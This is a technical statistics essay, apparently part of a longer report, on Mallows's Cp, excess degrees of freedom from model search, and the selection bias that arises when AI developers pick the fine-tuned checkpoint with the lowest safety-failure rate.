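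The number of degrees of freedom the search adds depends heavily on the predictors' true effects. Tibshirani considered 100 predictors, ten of which had very strong effects of eight standard errors each. With a threshold that selects ten predictors on average, the search adds almost no degrees of freedom, because it picks the same ten every time, as if the model had been fixed in advance. With a threshold that selects five, it adds more than 30, because many different sets of five are about equally good. Cp's threshold is low enough that it selects the ten strong predictors and about 14 of the 90 useless ones, and the formula gives 37 degrees of freedom for searching those 90.

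No such formula exists for correlated predictors, so Tibshirani used simulation. In one example with 20 observations and ten predictors, a search kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average but used about nine degrees of freedom.

Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, extended the idea to any fit that can be written as a matrix times the labels, $\hat y=S(y)\,y$, where the matrix may depend on the labels. They defined the search cost as the true degrees of freedom minus the average trace of $S(y)$. It is zero for a fixed linear smoother. They found that it is large for regression trees, which have to search for their splits.

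The lasso is an exception only when the amount of shrinkage is fixed. Its degrees of freedom are then no more than the average number of predictors it selects, because shrinking their coefficients toward zero exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. When the analyst picks the amount of shrinkage by minimizing SURE, the excess comes back. In Tibshirani and Rosset's simulations of soft-thresholding, which is the lasso with uncorrelated predictors, the excess seemed to grow with the number of observations, perhaps in direct proportion.

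### When a long list of candidates costs little

The number of candidates is a poor guide to the excess degrees of freedom. Multiplying all the ordinary least-squares predictions by a common factor between 0 and 1 gives infinitely many candidates, one for each factor. Tibshirani and Rosset show that choosing the candidate with the lowest corrected error adds at most two excess degrees of freedom, however many predictors there are. The candidates differ only in this factor, so choosing among them can fit only a little of the noise.

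Choosing the lowest score also adds little bias when the models are nested. The analyst puts the predictors in a fixed order before seeing the labels, then compares the model with the first predictor, the model with the first two, and so on. If the tenth predictor happens to fit the noise, the analyst can only include it along with the nine before it, and a long run of useless predictors rarely reduces the squared error by more than the penalty it adds. Tibshirani and Rosset prove that when there is no signal, the excess is always below 10 degrees of freedom, however many models are compared.

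The limit of 10 is generous. Their proof replaces some probabilities with upper bounds, and keeping the exact values gives

$$\mathrm{edf}=\sum_{d=1}^{p}\frac{d^{\,d/2}\,e^{-d}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first term is the 0.415 of a single optional predictor. Twenty terms add up to about 1.6, and further terms add almost nothing.

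These figures can be compared directly for 20 useless, uncorrelated predictors, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1:

| What the analyst chooses | Candidates | Excess degrees of freedom | Lowest score is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common shrinkage factor | infinitely many | at most 2 | at most 0.04 |
| Where to stop on a fixed path | 21 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| The best single predictor | 20 | 3.9 | 0.08 |
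| Any subset | 1,048,576 | 8.3 | 0.17 |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of candidates, but the excess in the third is more than twice as large. It also keeps growing as the list of single predictors gets longer, while the excess for the fixed path levels off.

Checkpoints from a single training run resemble nested models, because each one starts from the weights of the one before and choosing among them means deciding where to stop. Checkpoints from separate runs with different data or random seeds are more like the single predictors, because each can fit different accidents in the training labels and the developer can choose the luckiest. Trying many combinations of data sources is closer to searching over subsets. If these comparisons hold, 20 checkpoints from one run should bias the lowest score less than 20 checkpoints from 20 runs.

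The nested result applies to checkpoints only by analogy. It is about least squares, where a larger model can always reproduce a smaller one, whereas a later checkpoint may have lost an ability that an earlier one had. The limit of 10 also assumes that there is nothing to learn, which is hardly true of a fine-tuning set. For nested models with a real signal, the only fully general limit that Tibshirani and Rosset give is $\sqrt{2p}\,p(p+1)$, which they describe as very loose. With 20 predictors, that is more than 2,600 degrees of freedom, which is useless with 100 observations.

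### Mallows's warning about close competitors

Mallows based his warning against simply taking the lowest point on a Cp plot on calculations in the 1973 paper of how much the scores vary. Adding an unimportant predictor changes Cp by 1 on average, with a variance of 2, so two models can easily differ by a unit or two by chance. Mallows hoped such calculations would "give pause" to anyone inclined to read meaning into differences of a few units.

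For uncorrelated predictors and a large sample, Mallows compared the squared error of the lowest-Cp model with that of a regression that keeps all the predictors. The result depends on the size of each true coefficient relative to its standard error. If this ratio is below 0.78, choosing the lowest Cp does better, because it usually drops a predictor that was not worth estimating. Above 0.78 it does worse, and it is worst at a ratio of 1.88, where its error is 165% of the full regression's. Once the ratio is well above 3, it nearly always keeps the predictor and the disadvantage fades. A stricter rule has a worse worst case, and testing at the 5% level can raise the error to 246% of the full regression's.

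Borderline predictors also distort the score most. Tibshirani and Rosset's formula for one optional predictor gives an excess of 0.415 degrees of freedom when its true coefficient is zero. The excess peaks at about 0.575 when the coefficient is near the threshold of 1.4 standard errors, then falls toward zero as the coefficient grows. When many predictors are borderline, many models have almost the same Cp. Mallows warned that when a large number of subsets are "close competitors", "no selection rule can be expected to perform reliably."

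Such data are not rare. Other analysts had calculated Cp for 58 subsets of the ten predictors in the data set that Hoerl and Kennard used for ridge regression. Mallows derived a test of whether a subset is compatible with the data, and 39 of the 58 passed.

The 20 checkpoints in the running example are an extreme case of closely matched candidates. They are all equally safe, so choosing the one with the lowest score distorts only the score. In the regression example, the choice also produces a worse model, one that includes useless predictors.

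### The 2021 erratum

Some of the published bounds on the excess have turned out to be wrong. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found an error in Tibshirani and Rosset's analysis of subset regression. The correct expression for the excess has two terms:

$$\mathrm{edf}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon^\top H_{\hat s}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}-\mathrm{df}_{\hat s}\right]+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(H_{\hat s}\,\mu)^\top\varepsilon\right]$$

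Here $H_{\hat s}$ is the matrix of the chosen model, $\mu$ is the vector of true means and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The first term measures how much of the noise the chosen model fits beyond what its nominal degrees of freedom account for. The second term, which the original paper left out, has mean zero for a model fixed in advance, because it is a constant multiplied by noise of mean zero. Its mean can be nonzero for a chosen model, because the noise affects which part of the signal the model retains.

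With no signal, $\mu$ is zero and the missing term disappears, so the figure of 0.415 per predictor is still correct. The definition of excess optimism, the inequality against the best fixed choice, and the results for nested models and for the common shrinkage factor do not use the faulty expression. The bounds for arbitrary collections of subsets do use it, including one that capped the excess at 20 times the logarithm of the number of candidates plus 0.054 times the size of the largest model.

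Cauchois and colleagues prove a replacement that covers any finite set of linear smoothers whose matrices do not magnify the labels too much. Let $|S|$ be the number of candidates and $r$ the best candidate's expected total squared distance from the true means, in units of $\sigma^2$. For least-squares regressions, if $r$ is at least as large as $\log|S|$, then

$$\mathrm{edf}\le C\sqrt{r\,\log|S|}$$

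Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises it by only about half. They conclude that the paper's main results on subset regression hold "with a few tweaks". But they do not give a value for the constant $C$, so although the bound shows how the excess can grow, an analyst cannot use it to correct a particular score.

The error also affects a separate claim about best-subset selection, that a search over $p$ predictors never adds more than $2.29p$ degrees of freedom, whatever the threshold. Tibshirani's exact formula contradicts this. With 100 uncorrelated predictors, and with the true coefficients and the threshold all at eight standard errors, the search adds about 319 degrees of freedom, more than the claimed maximum of 229. This threshold is much higher than Cp's, at which uncorrelated predictors add at most 0.575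 degrees of freedom each.

### Estimating the excess with the bootstrap

Where no formula is available, an analyst can estimate the excess by refitting to artificial labels, as for the degrees of freedom of a single model, but repeating the entire search each time. Tibshirani and Rosset's version, a form of the bootstrap, has five steps:

1. Fit all the candidates to the real labels and find the one with the lowest corrected error.
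2. Treat its fitted values as if they were the true means, and add fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to create an artificial set of labels. Do this $B$ times, for example 1,000.
3. For each artificial set, fit every candidate again, calculate every score again and keep the new winner, which may differ from the original one.
4. Estimate the covariance between each artificial label and its final fitted value, add these up and divide by $\sigma^2$. This estimates the degrees of freedom of the whole procedure. Subtract the average nominal degrees of freedom of the winners.
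5. Multiply the result by $2\sigma^2/n$ and add it to the original lowest score.

The third step matters most because an analyst who refitted only the original winner would recover its nominal degrees of freedom and miss those added by the search. The method does not require the fitted values to change smoothly with the labels, so it can work even when the winner changes abruptly.

Tibshirani and Rosset tested the bootstrap estimate of the excess on the common shrinkage factor and on soft-thresholding, with 10 to 5,000 observations and 5,000 repetitions of each setting. The estimate was accurate when there was no signal. It was less accurate when there was one, particularly in large samples, where these problems have as many unknown means as observations. In those samples, the bootstrap greatly underestimated the shrinkage procedure's total degrees of freedom. The nominal figure from the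 same simulations was too low by a similar amount, so the estimated excess, which is the difference between the two, was still reasonably close.

They also tried the variant that Breiman and Ye proposed, which centers the artificial labels on the real labels instead of the fitted values. It greatly overestimated the total degrees of freedom and gave erratic estimates of the excess. Another variant resamples the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. It needs neither Gaussian noise nor a known variance, but they left studying it carefully to later work.

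Tibshirani and Rosset report that the bootstrap tends to underestimate the excess when there are many unknown means and a real signal, so the repaired score can still be too low and could make the model look safer than it is. The computation required is another obstacle. Repeating a small regression 1,000 times takes seconds, but the third step means training every candidate again from the beginning. If a developer's 20 checkpoints came from five fine-tuning runs, 1,000 repetitions would require 5,000 more runs to correct one number.

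## Where the linear-smoother assumptions fail for neural networks

Retraining every candidate thousands of times to correct Cp makes sense only if Cp was sound to begin with. Cp is sound for a regression on a few predictors, provided the analyst wants the in-sample error. Neural networks differ in that they can fit their labels exactly, learn by gradient descent, and have internal features that change with the labels. Safety training adds a further difficulty because it is often unclear what the labels are.

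### Models that fit every label

A network with enough parameters can reproduce all of its training labels. Statisticians call such a model an interpolator. Its training error is zero and it has $n$ degrees of freedom, so its corrected error is

$$0+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\times n=2\sigma^2$$

whatever the architecture or the number of training steps. If 20 checkpoints all interpolate the same data, a developer who ranks them by Cp has a 20-way tie. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, note that AIC and the related criterion BIC fail to separate interpolating regressions for the same reason.

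The score is exactly right as an estimate of in-sample error, because every interpolator, including one-nearest-neighbor prediction, has an in-sample error of $2\sigma^2$. Curth uses this fact to explain why statisticians were slow to notice "double descent", in which test error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then falls as more parameters are added. When Curth fitted linear regressions with more and more features to 100 examples, the second descent appeared only in the out-of-sample error. It could not have appeared in the in-sample error, which is the same for every model with more than 100 features.

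Interpolators, models that fit every training label, can differ widely in their predictions on new inputs. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran a well-known experiment that trained decision trees on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A tree grown to full depth interpolates the training data, and so does an average of many such trees. Averaging more trees lowered the test error but would have left Cp unchanged.

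The value $2\sigma^2$ can be far too high. Patil and colleagues consider an interpolator whose out-of-sample error approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest error any model can have, as the data grow. In that limit, Cp is twice the true error. Cp can also be far too low when a model falls just short of interpolation. One example is least squares with 90 predictors, 100 examples, a noise variance of 1, normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model. The training error averages 0.10 and the penalty adds 1.80, so Cp averages 1.90, while the out-of-sample error averages 11.0.

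Interpolation also removes the usual source for estimating the noise variance. Mallows used the residuals of the largest regression, but an interpolator's residuals are all zero. The developer would need another source, such as labels from two independent annotators for each prompt.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Patil and colleagues respond to the tie by redefining degrees of freedom. They keep the comparison with least squares but replace in-sample optimism with out-of-sample optimism, the gap between a model's out-of-sample error and its training error. For least squares with $d$ predictors, normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, this gap is

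$$\sigma^2\left(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

Any other model's random-X degrees of freedom are the value of $d$ at which this expression equals that model's own gap. If $x$ is the gap divided by $\sigma^2$, then for large $n$ the solution is approximately

$$d\approx n\left(1+\frac x2-\sqrt{1+\frac{x^2}{4}}\right)$$

Suppose two checkpoints both interpolate 1,000 examples with a noise variance of 1, and their out-of-sample errors are 1.2 and 3.0. Both have 1,000 classical degrees of freedom and a Cp-corrected error of 2.0. The new measure, random-X degrees of freedom, does distinguish them, with values of about 434 and 697.

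However, the calculation started from the errors 1.2 and 3.0, which the developer was trying to find. Patil and colleagues state that they "presume an estimate of prediction error". In practice they get it from cross-validation, subtract the training error and solve for $d$. For the noise variance, they suggest using the error of the best model available. The resulting $d$ describes how complex a model is, but it cannot give the developer a new error estimate.

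Linear smoothers do have a penalty for new inputs that requires no such estimate. Luan and colleagues write $h_*$ for the weights that a smoother places on the $n$ training labels when it predicts at a new input, and define

$$\mathrm{df}_R=\mathrm{tr}(H)+\frac n2\left(\mathbb{E}\|h_*\|^2-\frac1n\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)\right)$$

For an interpolator this equals $\frac n2+\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}\|h_*\|^2$. One-nearest-neighbor prediction puts all its weight on one label, so $\|h_*\|^2=1$ and the total is $n$. If an interpolator spreads its weight thinly over many labels, the total is only slightly more than $n/2$, and the corrected error is close to $\sigma^2$.

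A developer could calculate this from a sample of unlabeled new inputs. But the formula leaves out excess bias, Luan and colleagues' term for the additional systematic error a model makes on new inputs compared with its training inputs. Excess bias depends on the true relationship between inputs and outputs, which is unknown. One of their error estimates also varied so much near the point of interpolation that it could turn negative, and they had to correct it.

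### Stopping gradient descent early

Many training runs stop before the model fits every label, so their checkpoints do not tie. For least squares, these unfinished models have a simple structure. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats the update

$$\hat\beta_k=\hat\beta_{k-1}+\frac{\delta}{n}X^\top\bigl(y-X\hat\beta_{k-1}\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. Each update is linear in the labels, so the fitted values after $k$ steps are a fixed matrix $H_k$ times the labels. Every checkpoint on the path is therefore a linear smoother, with

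$$\mathrm{tr}(H_k)=\sum_j\left[1-(1-\delta s_j)^k\right]$$

degrees of freedom. The $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. With a step size of 0.01, a direction with $s_j=1$ counts as 0.63 of a degree of freedom after 100 steps and more than 0.99 after 500. Cp with this trace is unbiased for the in-sample error at any step that the analyst fixed in advance.

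For out-of-sample error, the usual choice is a close relative of Cp called generalized cross-validation, or GCV:

$$\mathrm{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{\bigl(1-\mathrm{tr}(H)/n\bigr)^2}$$

When $\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$ is small, the generalized cross-validation (GCV) score is roughly the training error times $1+2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$, which is Cp with the training error in place of the noise variance. For ridge regression, GCV converges to the out-of-sample error even when there are about as many predictors as examples. Early-stopped gradient descent shrinks coefficients much as ridge regression does, so one might expect GCV to work there too.

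Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that it does not. They made the conditions favorable on purpose:

- The inputs are independent standard normal variables, the true relationship is linear, and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance.
- The number of predictors $p$ and the number of examples $n$ both grow, and $p/n$ approaches a positive constant.
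- The step size shrinks to zero while the number of steps grows, so that the total training time $k\delta$ approaches a constant $T$.

Under these conditions, for any limiting ratio $p/n$ and almost every stopping time $T$ (all but a set of total length zero), the difference between GCV and the true out-of-sample error does not converge to zero. Collecting more data while keeping $p/n$ fixed therefore does not fix the problem.

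GCV fails worst when there are more predictors than examples, because it then grows without limit as training continues while the true error stays finite. Suppose the labels of 100 examples are pure noise with variance 1, and training has removed the residual in 99 of 100 directions and cut it to a tenth in the last. The training error averages $0.1^2/100=0.0001$. The quantity $1-\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$ is $0.1/100=0.001$, and its square is 0.000001. GCV is therefore about 100, although the labels have a variance of only 1. Gradient descent fits some directions much faster than others, so this imbalance grows with training. In ridge regression, as the penalty approaches zero, the residuals in all directions shrink at the same rate, so GCV stays finite.

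Leave-one-out cross-validation succeeds where GCV fails. It trains $n$ models, each without one of the examples, and measures the error on the example left out:

$$\widehat R_k^{\mathrm{loo}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta_{k,-i}\bigr)^2$$

Patil and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out error converges to the out-of-sample error uniformly over all steps of the training path. The step with the lowest leave-one-out error is therefore, in the limit, as good as the best step on the path. The theorem does not require a linear relationship, and its conditions on the inputs and noise are mild. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 predictors, leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout training, while GCV moved far from the true error.

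A developer cannot allow for these failures by adding a fixed margin to the corrected score, because the errors have no consistent direction. With a noise variance of 1:

| Model | Corrected estimate | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 90 predictors and 100 examples | Cp: 1.9 | 11.0 |
| An interpolator that generalizes well | Cp: 2.0 | close to 1 |
| Long gradient descent, more predictors than examples | GCV: grows without limit | finite |

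An overestimate would meet the first condition for honesty. But a developer who does not know which row is closest to their model cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Features that change with the labels

All of these examples are linear in the labels. The last layer of a neural network combines features computed by the earlier layers. If the earlier layers were fixed, fitting the last with squared loss would be an ordinary regression. But training adjusts every layer in response to the labels, so the features also depend on the labels. Regression trees and boosting have the same problem, and for them the trace formula can leave out much of the true degrees of freedom.

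The neural tangent kernel is a way of treating the features as if they were fixed. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training and $\theta$ the weights after it. If the weights move only a little, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It does not depend on the labels, so its entries act as fixed features. Training with squared loss then becomes linear regression on those features, and every checkpoint is a linear smoother apart from a constant offset. The kernel, which is the table of inner products between the gradients at different inputs, determines the smoother matrix.

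According to Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks*, this approximation becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide, given suitable scaling and small learning rates. In that limit the weights stay close to their starting values, which theorists call lazy training. Real networks have finite width, and their features change during training. In the experiments in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, the gradient features of the same networks had a much lower effective dimension after training than before. A developer who counted degrees of freedom from the initial gradients would therefore get the wrong number.

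The linear approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because pretraining has already supplied most of the model's abilities and a short run may change the weights only slightly. A developer could check the approximation by comparing the linearized model's predictions with those of the fine-tuned one. Even if they matched perfectly, the network would still have the problems that interpolation and gradient descent cause for linear smoothers.

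Han and Imaizumi show that a correction can also work outside the lazy regime. During training, the first layer's outputs on the training inputs come to reflect those inputs' labels. Their algorithm cancels this influence by adding a weighted sum of earlier gradient terms, so that the outputs behave like outputs on new inputs. It then uses the corrected outputs to estimate the test error at every step, without held-out data or retraining. They prove that, for networks with several layers, this estimate converges to the true test error.

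This is close to what Cp would have to be for a neural network, but it depends on strict assumptions. The loss must be squared error. The features of each input must be independent of one another, and the label must depend on them only through a single weighted sum, plus noise. The activation functions, which make the layers nonlinear, must be smooth, which rules out the widely used ReLU. The words in a prompt are far from independent, and whether an answer is harmful is unlikely to depend on one weighted sum of them.

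### Measuring sensitivity by retraining

Stein's formula suggests a more direct approach, which is to change the labels slightly, train again and see how far the predictions move. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for networks that sort inputs into classes:

1. Code each class label as a row of zeros and ones, and train the network.
2. Add Gaussian noise, scaled down by a factor of 100,000, to the coded labels. Train again with the same initial weights, the same order of examples and the same random choices.
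3. For each example, multiply the change in its predicted probabilities by the noise added to its label, and undo the scaling. The sum over all examples estimates the degrees of freedom.

Multiplying by an example's noise isolates the effect of that example's label, because the effects of the other labels average out. Gao and Jojic measure error by the deviance, which is twice the log loss. The correction to the total training deviance is twice the degrees of freedom, as in AIC. Keeping all random choices the same reduced the scatter so much that one perturbed copy of the data was enough.

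On a synthetic data set of 5,000 examples, the networks had roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small color photographs, with 50,000 images each, also had far fewer degrees of freedom than parameters. A network with nine parameters, trained on the XOR function of two binary inputs, had four. Gao and Jojic attribute this to symmetries among the weights, but a simpler explanation is that XOR has only four distinct inputs, and any model that fits a separate value to each of them has four degrees of freedom.

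They also used the corrected score to rank networks of different sizes. Its rank correlation with five-fold cross-validation was between 0.985 and 0.994 on three data sets, and it needed two training runs instead of five. AIC with a simple parameter count had correlations between −0.67 and −0.95, so it tended to rank the networks in reverse order. A high rank correlation doesn't show that the estimated errors were accurate, since a score that was always half the true error would rank the networks perfectly. The networks were also small, with smooth activation functions and at most four hidden layers.

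Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, change the data by leaving examples out. They compare a run on the full data with a run that omits some examples, and track the difference between the two models' losses on the omitted examples. Averaged over examples, this difference $\bar\Delta$ obeys

$$\frac{d\bar\Delta}{dt}=-\bar c(t)\,\bar\Delta+\bar\epsilon(t)$$

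The contraction factor $\bar c$ measures how strongly the shared examples pull the two runs together, and the perturbation factor $\bar\epsilon$ measures how strongly the omitted examples push them apart. The perturbation factor depends on how much the gradients vary from one example to another. Under mild-looking assumptions about how errors change with sample size, the expected value of $\bar\Delta$ is at least the expected gap between test and training loss, and at most the expected gap for a data set with one fewer example.

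This approach estimates out-of-sample error and can be used with many architectures and smooth losses. On a two-class task with 50,000 digit images, the estimated test loss was 0.052 and the actual loss was 0.045. For a small convolutional network trained on 1,100 images, the estimate was 0.24 and the actual loss was 0.20. For a small vision transformer trained on 2,000 photographs, the estimate was slightly too low, at 0.529 compared with an actual loss of 0.546. These are good results for neural networks, but the experiments typically used 100 training runs, one for each reduced data set.

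*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) replaces retraining with calculus. It considers a network trained with squared loss and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, at a point where the total loss has a local minimum. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the prediction for example $i$ at the trained weights, and $M$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Then

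$$\frac{\partial\hat y_j}{\partial y_k}=\frac1n\,g_j^\top M^{-1}g_k$$

Setting $j=k$ and adding up gives Stein's divergence,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}=\mathrm{tr}\bigl(M^{-1}G\bigr),\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top$$

This is a trace formula for a nonlinear model. If the model is linear in its weights, $M=G+\lambda I$ and the trace reduces to the sum for ridge regression. With Gaussian noise of known variance, the formula would give an unbiased estimate of the network's in-sample error.

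The paper itself derives an upper bound on the gap between training and in-sample error, using the related quantity $D=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl((M^{-1}G)^2\bigr)$. With Gaussian noise, and with the loss defined as half the squared error, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2RD}{n}}+\frac{2\sigma^2D}{n}$$

where $R$ is the expected training loss. For ordinary least squares with 50 predictors, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the exact gap is 0.05 and the bound is 0.54. A developer who added the bound to the training loss would not understate the in-sample error on average, but would overstate the correction more than tenfold. In the paper's experiments, scores built from the same quantities tracked the observed gaps more closely.

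Both formulas require the weights to be at a local minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, but a checkpoint saved partway through a run is generally not at any minimum. The paper acknowledges that gradient-based training produces solutions that depend on the whole training path and may not be minima of this kind. For a language model with 70 billion weights, $M$ would have about $5\times10^{21}$ entries, so a developer could only approximate it.

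### What retraining would cost

The cost of the methods that retrain is easier to estimate. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on three passes over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or $1.3\times10^{20}$ in total. A processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 88 hours, so one run would cost about $260 at an assumed $3 an hour.

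| Method | Extra runs | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Jojic's perturbation, for one run | 1 | 88 | $260 |
| Yang and Chaudhari's leave-out estimate, for one run | 100 | 8,800 | $26,000 |
| Bootstrap of a choice among five runs, 1,000 repetitions | 5,000 | 440,000 | $1.3 million |
| Exact leave-one-out, for one run | 100,000 | 8.8 million | $26 million |

The method that needs the least compute is well within a developer's means. It takes one extra training run, which would cover every checkpoint saved along the way. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute per run, because the model has to write its own training answers. Language models also do much of their arithmetic with two or three significant digits, so rounding could erase a change of one part in 100,000 to a label. A larger change would survive, but the model's response to it might no longer approximate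 a derivative.

By comparison, running one checkpoint on 500 fresh prompts, at 1,000 tokens each, would take about three minutes at the same processor speed. Even if generating text were 100 times less efficient than training, the run would take less than five hours. Most of the effort would go into writing the prompts and checking the grades.

### What counts as a label in safety training

These computing requirements apply only if the developer has labels to perturb. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce approved answers, comes closest to the regression setting. At each position, the label is the next token of the approved answer, the prediction is a probability for each possible token, and the loss is log loss. Efron's covariance penalties and Gao and Jojic's method both extend to this case.

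The match is imperfect even here, because each token of the approved answer is the label at its own position and part of the input at every later one. If a second annotator wrote a fresh answer, most of the inputs would change along with the labels. To keep the inputs fixed, annotators would have to supply one new token after each prefix of the old answer, which is not how people write. The log loss is also a poor measure of the failure rate. Much of it comes from wording choices unrelated to safety, while a few tokens near the start may determine whether the model refuses.

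In preference training, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, and the label is 1 if the first is preferred and 0 otherwise. A common method fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Training a reward model on annotators' comparisons of two answers is logistic regression with a network in place of the linear formula. Every part of the covariance penalty therefore has a counterpart, with binomial deviance as the loss. If a share $\mu$ of annotators would prefer the first answer, the noise variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 when they are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% agree. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same structure.

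However, the penalty would correct an estimate of how well the model predicts annotators' choices, not an estimate of its failure rate. A language model can favor the safer of two answers in every comparison and still give most of its probability to a third, harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning departs further from regression. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with no correct answer for the model to match. The average score on a prompt depends on what the model writes, so it cannot serve as the fixed mean $\mu_i$ of the optimism theorem. The noise comes partly from inconsistent grading and partly from the model's random choice of words, and the second part changes from one checkpoint to the next. The failure rate is also an average of verdicts, not a squared loss.

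### The best case for a covariance penalty

A penalty is still possible, because the core of the optimism theorem needs neither squared loss nor a common noise variance. Suppose each training prompt $i$ has a fixed set of answers $a$. Let $z_{ia}$ be the recorded verdict on an answer, 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, and let $m_{ia}$ be its average over repeated independent gradings. The developer trains on the verdicts, and the finished model gives answer $a$ the probability $\pi_{ia}$. Its failure rate according to the training verdicts is $\frac1n\sum_{i,a}\pi_{ia}z_{ia}$.

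Fresh verdicts would be independent of the trained model, so the expected failure rate would be $\frac1n\sum_{i,a}\mathbb{E}[\pi_{ia}]\,m_{ia}$. Subtracting the expected training rate gives

$$\text{optimism}=-\frac1n\sum_{i,a}\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_{ia},z_{ia})$$

This is exact for any training method. A fail verdict on an answer normally makes the model less likely to give it, so the covariance is negative and the optimism positive. Suppose a grader fails a borderline answer 10% of the time, and a fail verdict lowers the model's probability of giving that answer from 0.30 to 0.10. The covariance is $0.09\times(-0.20)=-0.018$. On this prompt, that answer alone makes the training failure rate 1.8 percentage points too low on average.

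The formula does not need a finite bank. We can suppose that every answer the model might write during training has a verdict fixed in advance, and treat the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint, as a function of those verdicts. A developer could estimate the covariances by changing some verdicts at random, training again and recording how the probabilities change. At its strongest, the case for a Cp-like correction is therefore quite good, because the penalty exists without linearity and developers can estimate it by retraining, which may take a feasible amount of compute.

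A developer who can get new verdicts on the training prompts does not need Mallows's penalty. The penalty is valuable in regression because getting new labels at the old inputs may require a new experiment. With a safety-tuned model, the developer can run the finished checkpoint on those prompts again and have a second, independent grader judge the answers. This measures the in-sample failure rate directly, without retraining or estimating the noise.

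Many automated graders also always return the same verdict for the same answer. The verdicts then have no noise, so the covariances and the penalty are all zero, however closely the model has fitted its training prompts. Rosset and Tibshirani divide out-of-sample optimism into in-sample optimism, excess variance and excess bias. If the labels have no noise and the random choices in training are held fixed, only the excess bias remains, and Cp does not measure it.

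In Curth's nearest-neighbor simulations with no label noise, copying the single closest example gave zero in-sample error, but averaging several neighbors predicted better at new inputs. A checkpoint that had memorized a suitable refusal for every training prompt would likewise have zero training error and a Cp penalty of zero, but its failure rate on other prompts could be anything.

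## Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate on a shared evaluation

In the running example, none of the 20 checkpoints was trained on the 500 evaluation prompts, so a penalty like Cp's has nothing to correct. Taken alone, each measured failure rate is an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's true rate, but the lowest of the 20 is too low on average, for the same reason that the lowest Cp was.

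### Where the noise is

A checkpoint's measured failure rate differs from its true rate partly because of chance in which 500 prompts the developer sampled, which words the model sampled in each answer, and how an inconsistent grader scored those answers. This chance error is independent of the noise in the training labels. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured failure rate favors checkpoints that were lucky on the evaluation.

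A penalty based on the training data therefore doesn't correct for choosing the lowest score. Two developers could have the same 20 checkpoints. One decides before the evaluation to release the last checkpoint. The other releases whichever scores lowest, which this time is also the last one. The weights and training labels are identical, so any penalty calculated from them is too. But the first developer's procedure gives scores that are right on average, while the second's gives scores that are too low on average.

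The two corrections also depend on different sample sizes. Increasing the evaluation from 500 prompts to 50,000 would cut the bias from choosing among checkpoints to a tenth but would not change Cp's penalty. More training data would shrink that penalty but would not make a 500-prompt evaluation less noisy.

### The bias as a covariance

Let $z_{ik}$ be the verdict on checkpoint $k$'s answer to prompt $i$, 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. The measured rate $\hat r_k$ is the average of these verdicts over the $n$ prompts, and $r_k$ is the true rate. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the developer chooses checkpoint $k$ and 0 otherwise. The selection bias, the expected gap between the chosen checkpoint's true rate and its measured rate, is

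$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k I_k\,(r_k-\hat r_k)\Bigr]=-\sum_k\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[I_k\hat r_k]-\mathbb{E}[I_k]\,r_k\Bigr)=-\sum_k\mathrm{Cov}(I_k,\hat r_k)$$

The last step uses only the fact that each measured rate is unbiased, meaning $\mathbb{E}[\hat r_k]=r_k$. A low measured rate makes a checkpoint more likely to be selected, so the covariances are negative and the bias is positive.

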